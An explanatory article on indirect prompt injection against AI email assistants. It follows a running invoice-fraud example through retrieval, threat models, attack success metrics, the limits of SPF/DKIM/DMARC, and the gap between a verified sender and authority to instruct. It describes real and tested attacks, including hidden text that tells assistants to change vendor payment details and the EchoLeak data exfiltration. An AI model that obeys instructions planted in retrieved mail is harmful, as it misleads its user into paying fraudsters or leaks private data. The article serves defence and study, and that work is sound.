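# Prompt injection against AI assistants that read email: sender authenticity and trust in retrieved content

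## How an email assistant retrieves messages and how prompt injection enters

An AI email assistant answers questions about a person's mailbox and often does chores in it, such as drafting replies or sending messages. Its answers are written by a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text. The model wasn't trained on the mailbox, so the assistant first searches the stored messages and adds what it finds to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Retrieval makes the assistant useful, but it also lets anyone who knows the person's address put text into the model's input. Some people write that text to steer the model, which is called prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison recalls coining the term and naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as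 a command.

We will use one example throughout. Maria works in accounts payable. On Monday a supplier emails her invoice 1042, with the bank account number for payment. On Wednesday an attacker emails her a message that also mentions invoice 1042, but gives a different account number and contains a passage meant for any AI assistant that processes it. On Thursday Maria asks her assistant which account she should pay for invoice 1042.

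People in Maria's job already get a great deal of fraudulent mail. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and asked their accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000, attaching a fake invoice and a made-up email thread. When an assistant also reads the mail, a fraudster can try to deceive the assistant as well as the employee.

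### One request, step by step

Before Maria asks anything, the mail server runs its usual checks on each incoming message and stores it. An indexing program then cuts the message into passages, often about a paragraph long, and records the words in each one. It also computes a vector for each passage, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, describes an index that combines keywords and vectors, covers the user's mailbox, and adds the user's new material in near real time. The attacker's message therefore becomes searchable about as fast as the supplier's did, even if Maria never opens it.

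When Maria types her question, the assistant turns it into a search, ranks the passages and keeps the best few. Both messages mention invoice 1042 and discuss where to send money, so the search is likely to return both. Copilot retrieves only what the current user has permission to see, but the attacker's message is in Maria's own mailbox, so access controls do not exclude it. If she asks for a summary of her latest mail instead, the assistant takes the most recent messages without ranking them, and the attacker only needs to have written recently.

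Software then joins the pieces into the context, meaning all the text the model receives for one answer. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a study of email assistants in actual use, write the context at step *t* as

*C*ₜ = ⟨*P*, *I*, *M*ₜ, Ω⟩

Here *P* is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the assistant. *I* is the user's request, here Maria's question. *M*ₜ is the mailbox content retrieved so far, and Ω is the set of tools the model may call, such as searching, drafting, sending and deleting. The attacker can write only into *M*ₜ. But Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that everything is "concatenated together" before the model processes it. The attacker's passage therefore ends up in the same text as the developer's instructions and Maria's question.

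The model now produces either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is output in a fixed format, such as the name of a send-email function followed by an address and a message body. The model cannot access the mailbox directly, so ordinary software passes the call to the email service, which carries it out with whatever permissions Maria has granted. The result goes back into the context and the model runs again, so a single request can involve several rounds of searching and acting. A passage added to the context in the first round can influence all the later ones.

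### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the assistant's user and types text to override the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection doesn't require access to the assistant. The attacker places text in content that the assistant will read for another user, to make the model act for the attacker instead of that user.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval breaks this assumption, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They showed working attacks on Bing's chatbot, which used GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. They classed email as an active way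 to deliver an injection, because the attacker sends the text straight to the victim, and a doctored web page as a passive one, because the attacker must wait for a search to fetch it.

Prompt injection is also different from jailbreaking, although people often use the words interchangeably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful information, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as embarrassing only to someone else, even though their own users could lose money or data.

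The attacker's message contains a false account number, which is ordinary fraud and could fool a person just as well. It also contains text intended to change what Maria's assistant does, for instance to make it favour the new account or leave out the old one. Only that text is prompt injection. A model that always ignored instructions in retrieved mail would still have two account numbers in its context and would still need some reason to prefer the supplier's. Stopping injection and deciding which message to believe are therefore separate problems, and a defence may solve only one of them.

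Attackers have begun to combine the two in real mail. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice-fraud campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026, aimed mainly at financial controllers. The messages contained invoices for around $88,000, fake reply chains, and an instruction to email assistants that human readers could not see. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a case very similar to Maria's from another security company, Barracuda. An invoice email contained hidden text instructing the AI summarising it to add a priority item changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and both companies sell protection against such mail. Their examples are good evidence that attackers are trying this, but they don't show how often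 it works.

### What the attacker controls and what can go wrong

A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. The one used here, from Wu and colleagues, deliberately gives the attacker few abilities. The attacker knows Maria's email address and controls the text of the messages they send to it. They have not broken into her computer, her account, the mail server or the assistant, and cannot change the system prompt or her question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, makes nearly the same assumptions and also assumes that the victim occasionally uses the assistant for normal work. An attack that requires nothing from the victim beyond this normal use is called a zero-click attack.

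The attacker does not know when Maria will ask or how she will word the question, and normally never sees the answer. Besides knowing an email address, the attacker in the example has guessed or found out the invoice number. But sending email costs almost nothing, and a failed attempt may look like any other junk mail.

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. The result that looks mildest is a misleading answer, where the assistant gives Maria the attacker's account number and she makes the payment herself. Even an assistant that can only read mail and write summaries can cause this, and the loss may be the full value of the invoice. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model placed between users and their information could give wrong summaries of other people's emails, and that users would trust it too much to check.

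An unwanted action is a change the assistant makes in the world that Maria did not ask for. The assistant might delete the supplier's real message, or email a colleague from her account to approve the new bank details. Wu and colleagues note that the assistant's permissions limit which actions it can take, so it cannot send fraudulent email if it lacks permission to send email.

The remaining harm is leaked data. Maria's mailbox holds contracts, prices and password-reset links, and an attacker can use an injected instruction to try to make the assistant collect some of this and move it somewhere the attacker can read. Security researchers call this exfiltration. A leak can also be an unwanted action, as when the assistant emails a contract to the attacker. But a leak does not always require a send-email tool. In the EchoLeak flaw, the assistant's answer carried the data out when the user's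 software displayed it.

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any assistant with the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Loading an image from a website or offering the user a link to click can be enough to meet the third condition. An email assistant already meets the first two, because the mailbox holds private data and strangers can write to it. Outside communication is therefore the condition a designer can most easily remove.

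The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison says in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), so it isn't a general test of whether an assistant is safe, though it is sometimes quoted as one. He welcomes a broader rule from Meta, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an assistant working without supervision should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property extends the rule to unwanted actions. An assistant that only reads Maria's mail and answers her questions passes both tests, because it can't send data out or change anything, but it can still tell her to pay the wrong account.

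### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Wu and colleagues ran 480 controlled trials of an attack designed for email assistants, and 353 (73.54%) succeeded. In the same study, older attacks built from standard templates succeeded only 4.58% to 8.13% of the time. The rate depends on both the attack and the assistant, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

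Success rates also depend on what a study counts as success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message. A submission succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences in place failed to detect it, and the model called the send-email tool with the correct address and content. In the easier levels, the organisers guaranteed retrieval by always including the attacker's email. Skipping retrieval removes one of the attacker's obstacles, so success rates in such tests will tend to be higher than in tests of the whole chain.

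A rate per attempt can also make an assistant look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. If each email has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and twenty emails, that chance is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since an assistant that resists one message will probably resist a near copy. An attacker who varies the approach still gains from repeated attempts, but by less than the formula predicts.

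Two further measures apply to content filters, which try to detect suspicious text. Recall is the share of attacks that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. A filter set to flag more messages will usually catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned their classifiers to keep the false positive rate below 5%, the text classifiers had a recall of 60–68%.

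In a mailbox with 10,000 harmless messages and 20 attacks, a filter with 65% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 13 attacks and miss 7. It would also flag 500 harmless messages, so only about one flag in forty would point to a real attack. Because attacks are rare in most inboxes, even a false positive rate that looks small can overwhelm the people who review the alerts.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence it faces, whereas a static attack comes from a fixed list compiled earlier. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers used large computing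 budgets, which a petty fraudster may not have. The contestants in LLMail-Inject were also adaptive attackers, because the organisers told them which defences were running and gave them feedback on every submission. Maria's attacker gets no such feedback from her mailbox, but can often buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on their own inbox.

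## What sender authentication proves and what it leaves open

Before Maria's mail server stores a message, it checks the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, using three checks called SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Engineers built them to stop forged sender addresses, years before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox. A developer could also use the results to keep forged mail away from an assistant, but a "pass" proves less than the word suggests, which limits how much this would help Maria.

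### Two sender addresses

Email travels by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which originally gave the receiving server no way to confirm who had sent a message. Every SMTP message has two sender addresses. The sending server provides the envelope sender when it connects, and other servers return undeliverable mail to that address. The From address is inside the message, and it is the one Maria sees. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two often differ for honest reasons such as forwarding. But a dishonest sender can also put any address in the From line, including the supplier's.

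### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC work

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the envelope sender and ignores the From address. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The list goes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names. When another server connects to deliver a message, Maria's server takes the domain from the envelope sender, looks up the list, and checks whether the connecting server's IP address is on it.

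With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs parts of the message with a private key and adds a header containing the signature and the name of the signing domain. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS entry and checks the signature. If it is valid, a server with access to the domain's private key signed those parts, and nobody has changed them since.

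But anyone who owns a domain can publish an SPF list for it and sign mail with its DKIM key. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) points out that a message can therefore pass both checks with a forged From address, because neither examines that address.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) fills this gap by tying the other two checks to the From address. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current procedure for a receiving server:

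1. Take the domain from the From address.
2. Look in the DNS for a DMARC record covering that domain. If there is none, stop, because DMARC does not apply.
3. Collect the domains that SPF and DKIM have validated for this message.
4. Compare each of them with the From domain. If at least one matches, the message passes. Otherwise it fails.
5. If it fails, decide what to do with it. The server may take into account the policy that the domain's owner has published in the DMARC record.

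Engineers call the match in step 4 alignment. Write *F* for the domain in the From address and *A* for the set of domains validated by SPF or DKIM. When *F* has a DMARC record,

DMARC passes ⇔ at least one *a* in *A* is aligned with *F*

In DMARC's strict mode, the domain authenticated by SPF or DKIM must be identical to the domain in the From header. In relaxed mode, which is the default and which nearly all domain owners use, the two only need to belong to the same organisation's domain, so billing.supplier.example aligns with supplier.example. DMARC requires only one aligned domain, so a message that fails SPF can still pass if it has an aligned DKIM signature, which often lets forwarded mail pass.

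The domain owner can publish "none" to express no preference about mail that fails the check, "quarantine" to ask receivers to treat it as suspicious (which usually means putting it in the junk folder), or "reject" to declare it an invalid use of the domain. These policies are requests, and the receiving server makes the final decision.

The original DMARC specification was an informational document from 2015, according to EmailKarma's *Preparing your DMARC records for DMARCbis*. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* reports that in May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, replaced it with three documents and moved DMARC onto its standards track. The main document is a Proposed Standard, the entry level of that track. Most existing DMARC records still work without changes.

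Herr and Levine also caution that a pass shows only that the owner of the From domain authorised its use for the message. It does not show that the message is safe or true, or that the owner is honest. The checks also don't validate the part of the address before the @ sign. If Maria's supplier sends invoices from an account at a large webmail company, a DMARC pass shows only that the message came through that company, which may have millions of other customers.

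### Three messages to Maria

Suppose the supplier owns supplier.example, publishes an SPF list, signs its mail with DKIM and has set its DMARC policy to "reject". The attacker can send Wednesday's message, with the false account number and the passage aimed at the assistant, in at least three ways.

The simplest way to impersonate a supplier is to forge its address in the From line. The attacker sends the message from their own server and uses their own domain, attacker.example, on the envelope and in the signature. SPF passes because attacker.example lists that server, and DKIM passes because the signature is valid. DMARC fails because both results apply to attacker.example, which doesn't align with supplier.example, the domain in the From address. If the attacker puts supplier.example on the envelope instead, SPF fails because the supplier's SPF list doesn't include the attacker's server.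 The attacker also can't produce the supplier's signature without the supplier's private key.

The attacker can instead register a lookalike domain such as supplier-billing.example and set up all three checks for it. The message then correctly passes every check because it does come from supplier-billing.example. The checks don't establish whether that domain is connected to the supplier.

The third way is to break into a supplier employee's mailbox and send the message from there. The threat model in the previous section rules out a break-in at Maria's company but not at her supplier's. The supplier's server sends and signs the message like any other, so it passes every check under the supplier's real domain.

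| Message | From domain | SPF | DKIM | Aligned with From domain? | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged supplier address | supplier.example | Pass, for attacker.example | Pass, for attacker.example | No | Fail |
| Lookalike domain | supplier-billing.example | Pass | Pass | Yes | Pass |
| Supplier's compromised mailbox | supplier.example | Pass | Pass | Yes | Pass |

A supplier's genuine invoice would produce the same sender authentication results as a message from the supplier's compromised mailbox, so no rule that uses only those results can distinguish them.

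Herr and Levine acknowledge that DMARC directly combats only the forging of an exact domain, not visually similar domains or abuse of the display name. The display name is the free text beside an address, such as "Supplier Accounts". A fraudster can put the supplier's name there and send from an unrelated domain without failing any check. People fall for this when a mail program shows the name and hides the address. An assistant has the same weakness if its developer gives the model only the display name.

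Impersonating an email account and breaking into a real one are both established methods of payment fraud. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites Australia's national cyber security centre, which describes criminals using both methods, often with a supplier's or an executive's account, to redirect payments or change bank details. Barracuda's 2026 report on email threats lists account takeover among the stealthier methods that attackers are adopting.

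Barracuda also simulated an attack from a stolen mailbox, described in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026). Its researchers used a chief executive's mailbox to ask the finance team to change a set of bank details. In the simulation, the team complied and sent $247,500 to the attackers' account. The researchers had also set a forwarding rule that diverted the team's replies, so the chief executive never saw a request for confirmation. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes the work as a proof of concept that began with a compromised employee account and used Microsoft Copilot. The assistant was helping the intruder and was not the target of an injection, so the simulation does not measure injection success rates. It does show why a request from a real mailbox is so convincing, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC would give the recipients no reason to doubt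 it.

### Unenforced policies and forwarded mail

The checks catch only the forged message of the three, and in practice they don't always keep it out of the mailbox. The supplier in the example had set its policy to "reject", but many domain owners don't. According to a figure cited by Liu and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of the million most popular domains used a policy of "none" in May 2020. That figure is more than six years old and the share may have changed considerably, but it is evidence that an unenforced policy can be very common even among well-known domains.

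The new standard forbids receivers to change how they handle mail because of a "none" policy, although they can still act on their own judgement. Liu and colleagues found that even under "none", Outlook sent messages that failed authentication to the junk folder. Gmail and two other providers delivered them to the inbox and showed a warning when the user opened them. This warning protects a person reading the message on screen, but Maria's assistant works from stored text, so the model will receive the forged message without the warning unless the assistant's developer passes on the authentication result.

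A "reject" policy does not guarantee rejection either. Liu and colleagues tested 16 email providers and found that five put failing mail in the junk folder even when the domain owner had asked for rejection, which they counted as a weakness. Herr and Levine now require similar handling. A receiver must not reject a message solely because of a "reject" policy, and if it has no other information, it must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". The forged invoice may therefore sit in Maria's junk folder, where she will probably never look, but her assistant could still read it if the developer has indexed that folder.

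The standard is this lenient because legitimate mail also fails. Suppose the supplier sends an invoice to an old address for Maria's company, which forwards it to her. SPF will usually fail because the forwarding server isn't on the supplier's SPF list. The DKIM signature will usually stay valid if the forwarder doesn't change the message. Mailing lists often break the signature by adding a footer or changing the subject line. A list usually puts its own domain on the envelope, so SPF passes, but only for the list's domain. No passing check then aligns with the supplier's From address, so the message fails DMARC even though nobody has forged anything. Liu and colleagues say that many domain owners choose a weak policy for this reason.

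Herr and Levine report that, as a workaround, mailing-list software now rewrites the From address so that it aligns, sometimes by replacing the author's address with the list's. The rewritten message can pass DMARC, but the pass then authenticates the list rather than the person who wrote to it. If the supplier's invoice reached Maria through a shared billing list, the verified domain would be the list's, and her server would have no verified information about the supplier.

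Engineers have tried to fix this with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Each server that forwards a message records the authentication results on arrival and signs that record. That record can show Maria's server that the invoice passed DMARC before the forwarder changed it. ARC only helps if her server has reason to trust the forwarder, because a dishonest forwarder could sign a false record. Herr and Levine write that after a decade of work, no method of preserving the original From address through mailing lists, including ARC, has become widely used.

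Attackers can exploit the allowances that receivers make for forwarding. Liu and colleagues tested the 16 providers and four mailing-list services by sending genuine and forged mail through accounts they had created. They counted an attack as successful only if the forged message reached the inbox without a warning. By combining several weaknesses, they could send such messages that appeared to come from tens of thousands of popular domains, including those of the US State Department and major financial companies.

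Two of these weaknesses matter especially for anyone who relies on a DMARC pass. The first is that many organisations rent their email service from the same few companies, so their SPF lists authorise the same servers. The email company normally stops one customer from sending under another's domain, but some forwarding features got around that restriction, so an attacker's message could pass SPF for an unrelated domain. The second is that Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru placed too much trust in large forwarders and relaxed their checks for some mail arriving through well-known providers. Liu and colleagues reported the problems to the companies concerned, which may since have fixed particular flaws. Shared servers remain a structural problem, and Herr and Levine still warn that many domains publish extremely broad SPF lists. The standard's working group discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but could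 not agree to do it.

### Software that disagrees about a message

Chen and colleagues looked for failures under much more favourable conditions, assuming that the impersonated domain had configured all three checks correctly and that the receiver rejected every message that failed DMARC. They still found 18 types of attack. They tested these on 10 email providers and 19 mail programs and web interfaces, and every provider was vulnerable to some of them.

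Sender authentication can fail when programs reading the same message disagree about who sent it. Several programs are involved, often by different developers, and each has to work out for itself which text is the sender's domain. A deliberately malformed message can lead them to different answers. At six of the 10 email providers tested, one component of the mail server validated one domain while another applied the result to a different domain, so the server recorded a pass for a forged message. At all 10, the server could also authenticate one address while the mail program displayed another.

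These tests date from 2020, and providers may have fixed the flaws since. But an AI assistant adds another program that reads the message. The indexing program in Maria's assistant extracts a sender from each stored email, and it may not follow the same rules as the mail server. Chen and colleagues did not test assistants, so their results can't be used to estimate how often assistants fail. A developer can avoid most of the risk by having the indexing program store the exact domain that the server authenticated, instead of extracting it again from the message.

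The remaining group of attacks in the study involved replay, which means resending a message that a legitimate domain has already signed. A DKIM signature stays valid when someone resends the message, even from a different server. If the supplier's signature covers the whole message, an attacker who obtains an old invoice can only repeat what the supplier wrote. That could still mislead Maria if, for example, the invoice lists a bank account the supplier has since closed, but the attacker cannot insert instructions for her assistant. Some signatures cover only part of a message. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could add deceptive content to such a message while the legitimate domain's signature remained valid. All 10 providers were vulnerable to this too. The added content could also be an injection aimed at an assistant, and it would arrive with a valid signature from a company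 Maria trusts.

### Barracuda's October sample

Barracuda published research in October 2026 on a phishing campaign in which each message targeted both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. In the sample that Mascellino describes, the From and To addresses were the same, so the message looked like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam confidence score, which helped it pass filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation. The message carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and included the password. Hidden text was meant to make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, which could bring the reader back to an email they had ignored.

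Neither Mascellino nor Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, gives any SPF, DKIM or DMARC results for this sample, so it cannot be cited as proof that prompt injections get through sender authentication. A spam confidence score is a filter's overall rating of a message, and a message can get a good score for reasons unrelated to its authentication results, for instance because an administrator has exempted the sender from filtering.

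The matching sender and recipient addresses have at least two possible explanations. The attacker may have forged the recipient's own address, in which case an enforced DMARC policy could have stopped the message, and the weak point was the domain's policy or the receiver's handling of it. Or the attacker may have broken into a public-sector mailbox and sent the message to that same mailbox, with the real targets in blind copy. The message would then pass every check, and stricter enforcement would have made no difference. The published details do not establish which explanation is right, so it remains unclear whether stricter sender checks would have helped.

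Barracuda's advice, as Mascellino reports it, focuses on controls such as removing hidden content and requiring human approval for payments and changes to vendor details. It doesn't include stricter sender authentication.

### Checking the sender before the model reads the message

Sender authentication is still useful as a first line of defence for an assistant. Maria's mail server has usually checked the sender already, and Herr and Levine say that receivers should record the result in an Authentication-Results header. Before a message enters the search index, ordinary code could read the result recorded by the company's own server and exclude any message that failed DMARC. The code would need to ignore any similar-looking result supplied by the sender, who could have forged it.

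A DMARC check compares domain names, IP addresses and signatures, so an attacker can't get a forged message through by rephrasing the passage aimed at the assistant. Content filters, by contrast, have to judge text, and in the LLMail-Inject contest the text classifiers missed roughly a third of the attacks. Barring parsing flaws and the forwarding problems, an attacker has to use a domain they control or break into an account to pass DMARC, and either is harder than typing a false address. A domain the attacker controls can also acquire a bad reputation. Herr and Levine note that receivers can judge a domain by its authenticated mail, because they know the owner authorised its use.

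An assistant can also be stricter than a mail server, because a message it wrongly excludes is easier to recover. If a mailing list breaks the signature on a real invoice, Maria may never know the supplier sent it if the server rejects it, but she can still find it in her mailbox if the assistant only leaves it out of its search. A developer could therefore exclude everything without a DMARC pass, including mail from domains with no DMARC record. The assistant's answers would then be incomplete, because some suppliers will not have set up DMARC and some forwarded mail will fail. The assistant would need to tell Maria that it had skipped messages, or she might assume its answer was complete.

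The best use of the DMARC result is probably to compare the authenticated domain with the one in Maria's company's records. Suppose the accounts system lists supplier.example as the supplier's domain. The message from supplier-billing.example passes DMARC for that domain, but the domain doesn't match the one on file. Software will catch a small difference in spelling that a busy employee might miss. Without authentication, the attacker could defeat the comparison by writing supplier.example in the From line. The comparison also depends on an accurate list, and it will raise false alarms when a supplier changes its domain or starts using an outside billing service.

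If everything works as intended, checking for a DMARC pass filters out messages that forge the exact domain of an organisation with a DMARC record. Comparing the sender with a list of known suppliers can also expose lookalike domains and misleading display names in messages that claim to come from those suppliers. Neither check catches a message sent from a supplier's compromised mailbox, because its verified domain matches the one on file.

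Neither check necessarily stops prompt injection from a sender who doesn't impersonate anyone. The attacker could write to Maria from attacker.example, under a real name, and mention invoice 1042 so that the assistant's search finds the message. The message would pass DMARC. Wu and colleagues' threat model does not include forging a sender. Maria could limit her assistant to known domains, but accounts payable staff regularly hear from new suppliers and from customers who have never written before, and an assistant that ignored all of them would be much less useful to her.

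Text from an excluded sender can also arrive inside an approved message. If a colleague forwards the attacker's email to Maria, the colleague's message passes every check, and its body contains the attacker's passage in full. The company's mail server may even sign that passage with DKIM under the company's own domain. The signature shows which domain took responsibility for sending the message, but it doesn't identify who first wrote each paragraph.

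## Whether a verified sender has authority to instruct the assistant

Suppose Anna, who works in purchasing at Maria's company, emails Maria from her own account. The message passes DMARC, and Anna really did send it. That doesn't make it safe for Maria's assistant to do what the email says, because the email could contain false information, and Anna may have no right to tell Maria's assistant what to do.

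### Authenticity, truth and authority

A message is authentic if it comes from the person or organisation it appears to come from. Sender authentication gives evidence of this only for the domain. An authentic message can still contain false information. Anna may honestly pass on an account number that she copied wrongly or that a fraudster gave her over the phone. Her message may also be accurate and still do harm, for instance if its attachment contains hidden text aimed at an assistant.

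Authority to instruct is the right to have the assistant carry out one's requests. Maria has this authority over her assistant, within limits that her employer and the developer set. Anna doesn't have it, even if she is honest. If she writes "please send me the signed contract", she is asking Maria, who may refuse or ask why. Much business email consists of such requests, so an assistant that obeyed all of them would be taking instructions from everyone who writes to Maria.

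The EchoLeak attack on Copilot relied on this confusion. Reddy and Gujral explain that its email read like a normal request to the human recipient, which helped it get past Microsoft's injection classifier. A person could have ignored the request, but Copilot caused the damage by acting on it.

A message can have authenticity, accuracy or authority without the other two. An attacker who writes from attacker.example under a real name sends authentic mail. A supplier's invoice can be correct even if forwarding makes it fail DMARC. Maria has the authority to tell her assistant to approve a payment even when she is mistaken about the account number.

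### From a verified sender to an instruction

The tempting argument has four steps:

1. The mail server has verified that the message comes from Anna.
2. Maria trusts Anna.
3. Therefore the text of the message is trustworthy.
4. Therefore the assistant may act on it.

Step 1 is already too strong, because the server verified only the domain, not the person who sent the email. An email sent by an intruder in Anna's mailbox would pass the same check.

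Step 2 is true only for some subjects. Maria relies on Anna to know which goods have arrived. She wouldn't let Anna change a supplier's bank details by email, and many companies forbid it so that no single employee can redirect a payment. If a developer gives Anna a single "trusted sender" mark, the assistant will trust her about bank accounts as well as deliveries.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because Anna may not have written all the text in her message. It could include a forwarded email, a quoted thread or an attachment from someone Maria has never heard of.

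Step 4 would fail even if Anna had written every word and all of it were true. Her honesty gives Maria a reason to believe her, and often a reason to do what she asks, but the decision is still Maria's. The company could give Anna some authority, for example by letting her ask Maria's assistant for delivery dates. That authority would come from the company's permission and would cover only delivery dates. A sound rule for a request *r* from a person *s* other than the user therefore has two conditions:

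the assistant may act on *r* ⇔ *s* really made *r*, and someone with authority has allowed *s* to make requests like *r*

Sender authentication helps with the first condition. It can't help with the second, which depends on a decision by Maria or her employer.

### Other people's text in a trusted message

A message that Anna forwards passes the sender checks as hers, even if someone else wrote the text in it. Suppose the attacker's email about invoice 1042 goes to Anna, who forwards it to Maria with the note "Is this one yours?" Anna has not endorsed the email's contents, and may even have forwarded it because it looked odd.

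Replies can cause the same problem with an even more trusted sender. If Maria writes back to ask the attacker who they are, her mail program will usually quote the original message below her answer. Her sent folder then contains the attacker's passage in an email from Maria herself, the one person whose requests the assistant should follow. A rule that the assistant may obey only text from Maria's address would let this passage through.

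The outside organiser of a calendar invitation writes its title and description. Once the event is in Maria's calendar, an assistant that summarises her day will read it along with her own appointments. Controls built for email may not cover invitations. For example, Microsoft has a rule that keeps Copilot from processing items with chosen sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", but the rule doesn't support calendar invitations.

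Shared files are harder still, because they often have several authors. Anna might share a report that includes two pages from a supplier and a table from a website. The file system will correctly show Anna as the owner, but the assistant can't determine from that who wrote any particular paragraph.

### When Maria says "do what Anna's email asks"

Maria can authorize her assistant to follow instructions that someone else wrote. If she tells it to do what Anna's email asks, it can no longer ignore every request in retrieved mail, because its task is now to follow one of them. The difficulty is working out how much authority Maria has delegated.

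Maria probably means the request she read or expects from Anna. Her literal instruction, though, covers everything in the message, including a quoted thread she didn't scroll down to and text she couldn't see. If Anna wrote "please send me the delivery dates for order 88" above a forwarded email asking for a list of supplier contracts, Maria has asked the assistant to send only the dates.

A careful assistant would therefore limit the delegation to the one message Maria meant, to the part Anna wrote, and to actions Maria could reasonably have expected. It would not extend Anna's authority to anyone else. If Anna's email says to follow the steps in an attached supplier document, Maria has relied on Anna's judgement, but she hasn't agreed to let the supplier instruct the assistant. The assistant could list the steps in the document and ask her which to carry out.

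Asking also helps when the scope is unclear. Maria might see "Send the delivery dates for order 88 to Anna" and approve it. Her authority then applies to a specific action she has seen, rather than to whatever the email contains. An extra question is a small burden for a bank transfer but irritating for every routine reply, and people who see too many questions tend to approve them without reading.

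Standing instructions are riskier. If Maria says "handle anything Anna sends me", she is authorising messages that don't exist yet, including any that an intruder might send from Anna's account.

### Rules that admit only internal or approved senders

An organisation can avoid many of these judgements by keeping outsiders' mail away from the assistant. Microsoft offers a rule that does this for Microsoft 365 Copilot through Purview Data Loss Prevention, a product for controlling how company data is used. When an administrator turns the rule on, Copilot no longer refers to external emails, summarises them or bases answers on them. Microsoft began a public preview in June 2026 and has postponed the general release from January to June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). The rule is off by default, and Asböck shows in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that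 Copilot returns external messages in that configuration. According to Microsoft's product roadmap, the rule also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's registered domains and does not inspect the body, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the message. Ferreira reports in *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* that Microsoft used the phrase "deterministic protection" for a similar control it planned to release in 2025. But the domain comparison is only as reliable as the sender checks before it. If a forged message with the company's own domain reached the mailbox, the comparison alone would class it as internal.

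Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test with a message from Google about payments. With the DLP rule on, the message stayed in the inbox but Copilot could not find it. The test used ordinary mail, not an attack, but the rule should also exclude an injection sent directly from an outside domain.

The table applies the documented rule to items that Maria's assistant might search.

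| Item | Who wrote the relevant text | Does the rule exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email to Maria | Attacker | Yes |
| Supplier's genuine invoice | Supplier | Yes |
| Email from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 environment | Colleague | Yes |
| Anna's forward of the attacker's email | Attacker | No |
| Attacker's document, saved in the company's SharePoint | Attacker | No |

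The last two results are inferred from Microsoft's description of the rule, not from a test. Anna's forward has an internal sender, and the rule doesn't examine the body. Copilot also continues to use files in SharePoint and OneDrive, which Microsoft counts as trusted internal sources even though employees often save outside documents there.

The rule makes the assistant much less useful to Maria, because suppliers' invoices, payment reminders and answers to her queries all come from outside. Office 365 IT Pros note that companies get valuable information from trusted partners by email, and that the rule treats mail from sister companies as external even when Microsoft's software links them as one organisation. The rule also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on. That makes sense for security, because an old message can contain an injection too, but it means the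 same question may suddenly get a different answer. Copilot tells users that it has restricted some content, so Maria would at least know that an answer might be incomplete.

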